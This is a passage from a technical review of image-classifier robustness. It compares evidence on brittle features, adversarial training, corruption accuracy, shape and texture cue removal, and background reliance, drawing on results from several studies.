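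The non-robust set is also unusually hard to learn from without labels. A picture that looks like a frog is labeled "ship", and only the faint alteration matches the label. A method without labels will mostly learn to represent the frog. In the robust set, the visible object matches the label. The comparison therefore doesn't separate whether a feature is brittle from whether it is prominent. A hairline fracture in an X-ray is a real feature, but it would be at the same disadvantage because it is faint.

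Some of the results also show only partial failure. Contrastive learning had a ratio of 0.43 on the non-robust CIFAR-10 set. At that ratio, a method that reaches 80% accuracy on ordinary images would reach about 35%, well above guessing.

The separation between methods also depends on the details of the attack's objective. Attacks that used the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while attacks that used the ordinary classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. When Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack so that it only pushed an image's features away from their original values, accuracy fell to 33.2%. They acknowledge that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

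The experiments do support a more modest claim, that different training methods favour different brittle features, while robust features work fairly well for all of them. Networks that learn without labels may still rely on brittle features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) attacked seven networks trained without labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Averaged over several attacks, these networks lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy, compared with 55% for a supervised network. Such losses can come from flaws as well as from useful features, but they give no sign that the problem is limited to supervised learning.

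### Robust images and attack accuracy

Li and colleagues also dispute that robust features are enough to make a network robust. They attacked networks trained on the robust CIFAR-10 set with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of strong attacks. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the accuracy of supervised networks was 19% to 21% when they were trained with ordinary image augmentation and 8.2% without it. They then rebuilt the set from a network trained against per-pixel attacks. Under a limit of 4/255, accuracy was 3.5% for supervised learning and 0.2% for contrastive learning. They conclude that weaknesses lie in the network as well as in the data.

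The original results already showed much of this gap (21.9% against 70.9% under an attack of 0.5). Ilyas and colleagues traced part of it to a mismatch between the training and test images. Under an attack of 0.25, one such network was 77.3% accurate on its own training images, 62.5% on new images built the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary images.

Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently, proposing that brittle features return when a network trains on the robust set. The network they trained on this set was 84.5% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but 2.0% accurate under an attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They also measured whether attacks change features that several copies of a network share, and found that few of the successful attacks at this strength were bugs peculiar to one network. When they used the new network to build a second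 "robust" set, its images looked like those of the non-robust set, with no visible trace of the target class.

On this account, a network can compute a robust feature, such as the outline of a ship, from many small brittle patterns. A picture that contains the outline also contains the patterns, so a network given standard training can learn the patterns instead. The robust set would then not have isolated robust features, and its weak results would be poor evidence of what those features can do. The evidence is not conclusive, because the copies in the comparison were trained on the same robust set, and a weakness that this set gives to every network would look like a shared feature.

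*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) avoided uncertainty about what a dataset contains by using artificial data with known non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones, and the dropped features were exactly the non-robust ones. The paper links this result to Gorton and Lewis (2025), who attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it can keep separate. If adversarial training discards the brittle features, the remaining ones interfere with each other less. Non-robust features and superposition are therefore compatible explanations of adversarial examples.

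### Brittle features in corrupted and unaltered images

A network trained only on brittle features can also be used to test the first premise of the argument from corruption accuracy, that corruptions destroy such features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* did this with its random-target networks. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 4/255 in images of 32 by 32 pixels.

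The networks did well on clean images, scoring 59.2% on tissue samples in nine classes, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Noise, blur, altered contrast and similar damage reduced their accuracy to just above guessing on four of the five datasets, all except the pneumonia one.

This and the comparison with adversarial training both support the premise for these datasets. For the tissue samples, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 24.9% to 45.8%. But the results are averages over many corruptions, so they do not show whether fog-like and noise-like damage have the same effect. The random-target sets are also open to Goh's objection about leakage, and a network trained on attacked images may handle corrupted ones badly for reasons other than the loss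 of brittle features.

Brittle features may also mislead a network on unaltered images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. Only the standard network was right on 10.0% of the ImageNet test images, and only the adversarially trained one was right on another 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the standard network's errors on that 4.3% to brittle patterns that point to the wrong class. Removing the finest detail from these images let the standard network label 31.8% of them correctly.

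They then moved the fine detail of these images onto other images that both networks had labelled correctly. The standard network repeated its original mistake on only 0.17% of the combinations. The misleading patterns seem to work only in combination with the rest of their original image. In contrast, a network trained on the alterations in the fixed-target set learns something that holds for thousands of new photographs.

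How Zhang and colleagues selected the images may explain part of the result. The standard network misclassified all of the original images, so any change to them could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges corrected its predictions on about a third of these images but caused a similar number of new errors on others. Two standard networks that differ only in their random seeds would also disagree on some images, and comparing them would show how much of the 4.3% reflects ordinary disagreement.

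### Do brittle features generalise?

The argument from transfer assumes that brittle features are specific to a network's training data. The fixed-target experiment refutes this assumption if "training data" means the individual training images. Using only brittle features, a network classified 43.7% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, even though the robust features in its training images pointed to the wrong class. Brittle features worked about equally well on a newer test set, and for several network designs.

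If the assumption concerns the whole collection of images, the experiments do not settle whether it is true. If the test images shared the faint camera pattern from the earlier toucan example, an attacker could add that pattern to other pictures, and a network that learned it from them would recognise toucans in the test images. Good accuracy on new images from the same source therefore does not show whether the network learned such a pattern, which is useless for other tasks, or the fine detail of a toucan's feathers.

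Li and colleagues come closest to testing the wider assumption, but they changed the training method and kept the same classes. A more direct test would freeze a network trained on the fixed-target set, train a new head on its features for a different task, and use an untrained network of the same design as the baseline. If the brittle features did no better than this baseline, but features from a robust set did, that result would support the assumption, which now lacks such evidence.

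## Direct tests, and where they contradict the indirect signs

Training a new network on attacked images shows which features it can learn. To test directly which features an existing classifier uses, researchers either search for the small input change that most harms its performance or remove one chosen cue and count the extra errors. Fog is an indirect test because it removes an unknown mixture of features.

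Direct tests have assumptions too. The result of an attack depends on how well the attack finds failures, and it covers only changes within one limit. Cue removal works as intended only if it removes the chosen cue and nothing else.

### What attack accuracy measures

High accuracy under attack is easier to interpret than low accuracy. Suppose an attack can fully reverse every feature that is brittle within its limit, and a classifier's accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. On 60% of the images, the features the attack couldn't reverse were enough for a correct answer, so at most 15 points of accuracy depended on brittle features. If accuracy falls to zero instead, the attack may have reversed useful features or exploited a flaw like the one in Nakkiran's black and white images.

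The bound of 15 points holds only if the attack is strong. Gavrikov and Keuper attacked their networks in 40 steps of 2/255 per pixel, with the total change to each pixel limited to 0.5/255. Each step is four times the limit, so it overshoots, and the attack then moves almost every pixel back to the edge of the permitted range. Smaller changes go untested, and an attack with finer steps might find more failures. The 18.9% that a standard ResNet-50 scored in this test may therefore be too high.

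Ordinary accuracy also affects accuracy under attack. In the same study, the network trained with a budget of 8/255 was less accurate under attack than the one trained with 1/255, but it was also less accurate on ordinary photographs. It kept 96% of its ordinary accuracy under attack, compared with 92% for the 1/255 network and 25% for the standard one.

Two networks can have similar corruption accuracy and very different attack accuracy. One ResNet-50 was trained with PixMix and another with NoisyMix, which also mixes and alters images. Both were 77% accurate on ordinary photographs, and they were 52% and 54% accurate on ImageNet-C. Under attack, the PixMix network was 22% accurate and the NoisyMix network 51%.

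### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested reliance on cues that people can name. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and made four altered versions of each photograph:

- To remove global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which leaves many parts of the object whole.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. Its pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so parts such as a head or a wheel break up too.
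- To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test. Each saw one version of a picture for 0.2 seconds, then clicked on a written category name. Using written names avoids the icons that may have favoured shape in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

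| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

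The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three-quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

This is compatible with the cue-conflict test, even though ResNet-50 usually chose the texture there, because a classifier can prefer a cue without needing it. Suppose a shape cue $s$ and a texture cue $t$ are each +1 or −1, and a classifier answers with the sign of $s + 1.2t$. When the cues conflict, it always follows the texture, so its shape bias is 0%. In ordinary photographs the cues agree, so if the texture disappears ($t = 0$), the shape alone still gives the right answer. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also distinguishes the cue a classifier follows when cues conflict from the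 cue it depends on for ordinary recognition.

The cue-conflict images may also have favored texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image gets more evidence for the texture than for the shape.

The classifier in the example also shows that removing one cue at a time understates reliance on cues that duplicate each other. It would lose no accuracy if only the shape disappeared, and would fail only if both cues were gone. In a further experiment on ResNet-50 networks, Burgert and colleagues removed two cues together. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained.

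### How clean is the removal?

The procedures for removing texture and shape differ in strength. On 800 ImageNet pictures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, measured by local contrast and fine detail, and 80% of the shape, measured by edges. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left all of the texture and only 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the pictures lost about half of their texture, and 28% when they lost about four-fifths of their shape. These figures do not show which loss would lower its accuracy more if texture and shape were equally damaged.

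Shuffling also adds straight lines between the pieces. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied these lines from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. Nearly half of the loss could therefore come from the lines, although they also interrupt some outlines. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 35% with full shuffling, so its loss comes mostly from the broken shape.

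The choice of pictures also matters, because most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and these may contain more cues than usual. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. These losses were larger than on the selected pictures, but the finer distinctions between 1,000 classes could also explain that. In 88% of the classes, removing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture did. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, stone walls and spider's webs.

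Training exposure can distort a direct test just as it distorts corruption accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the newer networks were trained on images with pieces cut out, which resemble shuffled images. ResNet-50's rise from 28% to 62% under the newer training recipe may therefore reflect training on such images as well as a change in the cues the network uses.

The features a convolutional network relies on also vary with the subject matter of its images, so they are not a fixed property of such networks. Removing texture did much more harm when the same ResNet-50 design was trained on aerial photographs, and networks for medical images depended most on colour.

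### A second method with the opposite result

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, also removed one cue at a time, but with different procedures. They removed texture by letting a picture's colours spread along its edges, and hardly across them, in more than 16,000 small steps. They removed shape by dividing the picture into 32 irregular cells and filling each with material from a random place in the same picture.

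Let $Q_O$ be a network's accuracy on the original pictures, $Q_S$ its accuracy when only shape remains, and $Q_T$ its accuracy when only texture remains. If $s$ and $t$ are the averages of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ over all the networks in the study, the two scores are

$$S_{\mathrm{cd}} = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{cd}} = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

The first is a new measure of shape bias. A value above 0.5 means the network leans more towards shape than the average network in the study, so the value depends on which networks the study includes. The second measures how much accuracy remains when either cue is missing. The table shows four of the 43 networks, with accuracies in percent.

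| Network | Original | Only shape | Only texture | $S_{\mathrm{cd}}$ | $R_{\mathrm{cd}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 98.3 | 22.8 | 77.4 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-101 | 98.9 | 32.6 | 84.8 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 99.4 | 69.9 | 93.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, kept a third of its accuracy without texture and 86% without shape. By this test, it relies mainly on texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues found the opposite for ResNet-50. Across the 43 networks, $S_{\mathrm{cd}}$ had a rank correlation of 0.905 with shape bias on the cue-conflict images.

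The size of the pieces cannot explain the contradiction, because in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels the 32 cells average 1,568 pixels each, close to the 1,394 pixels of a piece in a 6 by 6 grid. The long diffusion process probably removes more texture than the bilateral filter. The studies also used different networks and scoring rules. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Taking the most probable category as the answer instead raised ResNet-50's figure for images without local shape from 28% to 36%.

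The results depend heavily on how the picture is cut up. Heinert and colleagues also tried square pieces in an 8 by 8 grid and diamond-shaped pieces of similar size. The networks' average accuracy was 69% with squares and 34% with diamonds, compared with 85% with the larger irregular cells. The new shape bias score had a rank correlation with the cue-conflict score of only 0.27 for squares and −0.30 for diamonds. A claim that a network relies on shape or on texture should therefore name the procedure that removed the other cue.

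The second score, $R_{\mathrm{cd}}$, had a rank correlation of 0.951 with average accuracy under corruption, compared with 0.793 for shape bias on cue-conflict images. The corruptions, which were not those of ImageNet-C, included blurring, which removes texture, and a scrambling of the image's wave patterns, which damages shape. Some of the correlation is therefore between the effects of two ways of removing a cue. The networks also differed in architecture and training data, which can raise both $R_{\mathrm{cd}}$ and accuracy under corruption.

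### Inside a network fine-tuned on corrupted images

Looking inside a network can show whether its features change when its corruption accuracy improves. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs corrupted with Gaussian blur or noise. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but they used the same corruptions for every network and no attack.

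Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, but accuracy on noisy and clean pictures hardly changed. Networks fine-tuned on noise likewise gained almost nothing on blur. According to Yin and colleagues, noise and blur both mainly disturb fine detail, so a network that had learned to depend less on fine detail should have improved on both.

Gao and colleagues examined the features by training a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the second-to-last transformer layer. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They compared the entries for a clean picture with those for its corrupted copy. The similarities were distributed almost identically before and after fine-tuning, so the network had improved on blurred pictures without its features becoming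 noticeably more stable. After fine-tuning, the correct label did become the leading candidate at an earlier layer.

These results fit the view that exposure can raise corruption accuracy while the features stay much the same. They are only suggestive, because each network had its own dictionary, and two different sets of features could produce the same distribution of similarities. The researchers also removed none of the features, so the comparison measures sensitivity, not reliance.

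### Objects and backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to isolate than textures, because a researcher can mark where the object ends. Moayeri and colleagues used this to compare standard networks with 20 adversarially trained ones. They took ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with five $\ell_2$ budgets and five per-pixel budgets from the collection that Salman and colleagues had released for their transfer study. They used five benchmarks:

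| Benchmark | What changes | Result for the adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 (10 classes) | Noise on the object only or on the background only | Relatively more sensitive to the background, with both kinds of budget |
| Salient ImageNet-1M (1,000 classes) | Noise on core regions only or on spurious regions only | Relatively more sensitive to spurious regions, with $\ell_2$ budgets only |
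| ImageNet-9 (9 classes) | The object moves to a background from its own class or from a random one | Larger loss than in standard networks for 9 of 10 $\ell_2$ networks and 5 of 10 per-pixel networks |
| Waterbirds (2 classes) | The bird appears on its usual or its unusual background | Larger loss for 10 of 10 $\ell_2$ networks and 6 of 10 per-pixel networks |
| ObjectNet (113 shared classes) | Household objects appear in unusual places, positions and views | A smaller share of ordinary accuracy remains |

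The noise tests compare how much accuracy a network loses when noise is added to the object and when it is added to the background. If the losses are 30 points and 10 points, the network is more sensitive to the object. Moayeri and colleagues scale the difference so that networks can be compared fairly even if some cope better with noise in general. As the $\ell_2$ budget grew, networks became steadily more sensitive to the background relative to the object.

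ImageNet-9 comes closer to measuring reliance than noise does, since noise measures sensitivity. It gives each object a real background from a random class, which breaks the link between background and label, much as Fisher and colleagues swap a variable's values between cases. The comparison images also have new backgrounds, but from the object's own class, so both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, and a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

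Waterbirds and RIVAL10 require a new last layer for each network, so their results depend partly on what that layer learned from the new data, as in fixed-feature transfer. ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation along with the background, so a network could do badly on it because of any of these changes. ImageNet-9 has neither problem, since it groups the networks' original labels into nine classes.

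Moayeri and colleagues found that all the networks kept roughly the same share of their ordinary accuracy on the noise, blur and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C, so corruption accuracy did not reveal the difference. These corruptions damage the object and the background alike, and whatever remains visible of the background still predicts the label. The comparison leaves out the weather corruptions, including fog. Gavrikov and Keuper's results include them and show much the same pattern on average. A standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, and one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 kept 55%.

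Using backgrounds can improve a network's accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each network on the two kinds of ImageNet-9 picture and tested each copy on the kind it was fine-tuned on. Copies that could use the background were more accurate on unattacked pictures, and in nearly all cases their advantage was larger under attack.

### Why a limited attacker makes spurious features useful

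Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. The correct answer $Y$ is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information. A network predicts $Y$ with its own weighted sum of all the features, using weights $\theta$. If the attacker may change the features $X$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the largest squared error is

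$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

The attacker adds the same amount, $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, to the error on every image. Adversarial training therefore penalizes both prediction error and a large $\|\theta\|_q$. Using spurious features can reduce $\|\theta\|_q$, even though it doesn't improve prediction.

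Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature that almost copies it. A network can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each with barely any change in its predictions. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a weight of 1/3 on it alone also gives nearly the same predictions. The table shows how far an attacker with $\varepsilon = 1$ can move the prediction in each case.

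| Limit on the attack | Attacker's reach equals | Core only | Half on each | Large spurious feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$, the total change | The largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| $\ell_2$ | The root of the summed squares of the weights | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| $\ell_\infty$, the change to each feature | The sum of the weights' sizes | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ limit, changes to all the features count toward a single total. If the network uses only the core feature, the attacker can put the whole change there. Spreading the weight across features forces the attacker to divide the change, so using the spurious feature helps. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so spreading the weight gains nothing. The spurious feature then helps only if it is so large that a change of $\varepsilon$ barely affects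 it.

Simulations with two core and three spurious features followed this pattern. As the budget grew, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it rose only after the researchers scaled up the spurious features. When they then broke the correlation between the core and spurious features, a model using all the features did worse than one using only the core features.

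Moayeri and colleagues also use the model to explain the exception in the noise tests, though they present this as a conjecture. With only ten classes, backgrounds differ greatly between classes, so an attacker needs a large change to make one look typical of another class. With 1,000 classes, a small change may be enough. The background would then count as a small feature, and per-pixel training would not favour using it. They also note that the model treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, although an object's colour in a photograph can be both.

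### Conditions under which the effect reverses

About half of the networks trained with a per-pixel limit relied on backgrounds no more than standard networks did, and some wide networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less. The linear model can explain why a network would ignore a spurious feature, but not why adversarial training would make it rely on the feature less than standard training does.

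Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, describe conditions under which this can happen. Their data have two classes, one core feature that always matches the label, and one spurious feature that matches it with probability $\zeta$. Each feature has a separability

$$m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

which is large when the two classes lie far apart ($\mu$) compared with the spread within a class ($\Sigma$). They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to attack the training data once, and train a second classifier on the attacked data. They then compare the two classifiers on unattacked data in which the spurious feature is useless ($\zeta = 0.5$).

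A per-pixel attack pushes each feature towards the wrong class by the same amount, which harms a weakly separated feature more. If the core feature has a mean of 3 for one class and the spurious feature a mean of 1, a push of 0.5 reduces these to 2.5 and 0.5. The core feature loses a sixth of its signal and the spurious feature loses half, so the second classifier can benefit from shifting weight to the core feature. If the spurious feature is better separated, the classifier can benefit from shifting weight to that feature instead.

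Wang and colleagues found that, under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a strong spurious correlation, accuracy on the balanced data rose when the core feature was easier to separate and fell when the spurious feature was easier to separate. With a moderate correlation, accuracy rose across a broad range of separabilities. They found no consistent gains under $\ell_2$ attacks, which fits the stronger background effect that Moayeri and colleagues report for $\ell_2$ training. Full adversarial training, with a new attack at each step, gave similar results on the same artificial data.

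The analysis shows that adversarial training does not necessarily increase reliance on spurious features. It doesn't establish why particular ImageNet networks departed from the trend, because it covers only linear classifiers, artificial data and a small perturbation budget of 0.01. Wang and colleagues also say that separability is hard to measure in real photographs, so nobody can yet use it to predict whether adversarial training will make a given network rely more on spurious features.

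### Comparing the measures

The next table compares the direct tests with the indirect signs for standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The shot noise row instead comes from a smaller CIFAR-10 network. The budgets differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Figures are accuracies in percent, except in the last row, where lower is better.

| Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained | Source |
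|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of 0.5/255 per pixel | 18.9 | 59.5 | Gavrikov and Keuper |
| Fog, ImageNet-C | 45.8 | 5.8 | Rusak and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C | 29.3 | 20.5 | Rusak and colleagues |
| Shot noise, CIFAR-10 | 59.3 | 82.8 | Ford and colleagues |
| Fixed-feature transfer to CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 94.8 | Salman and colleagues |
| Fixed-feature transfer to pet breeds | 90.9 | 82.5 | Salman and colleagues |
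| Share of accuracy lost with random backgrounds | 9.7 | 18.9 | Moayeri and colleagues |

Accuracy under attack and accuracy in fog give conflicting results because an attack makes tiny changes to an image, while fog makes large changes to coarse patterns of light and dark. The noise results vary with the dataset and the budget, and the transfer results vary with how much fine detail the new images contain.

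Accuracy under attack and reliance on backgrounds rise together because a small change to an image can hardly turn one background into another. No row contradicts the view that adversarial training moves a network away from features that tiny changes can reverse and towards any other features that predict the label.

Two measures may agree because they share a cause. In the $\ell_\infty$ networks studied by Gavrikov and Keuper, raising the budget from zero to 8/255 increased both shape bias and the share of accuracy kept on coarse detail alone, which rose from 0.62 to 0.78. The same setting drove both increases, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. The measures disagreed for the network trained only on stylised photographs, which had the highest shape bias in the collection but kept just 0.56 of its accuracy on coarse detail, less than the standard network.

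Agreement is more informative when the network wasn't trained to do well on the measure. One of the ResNet-50 networks was trained on images with random noise but never on attacks. Its accuracy under attack was 48.3%, compared with 18.4% for the standard network, although its ordinary accuracy was nine points lower. Training on noise can explain why the network handles noise well, but not directly why it resists attacks, so the result supports the geometric link that Ford and colleagues found between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. However, both tests measure sensitivity, so the network may have stopped using helpful brittle features or may only have lost a flaw like classifier B's. Swapping the features between images, as ImageNet-9 does with backgrounds, would distinguish the two cases.
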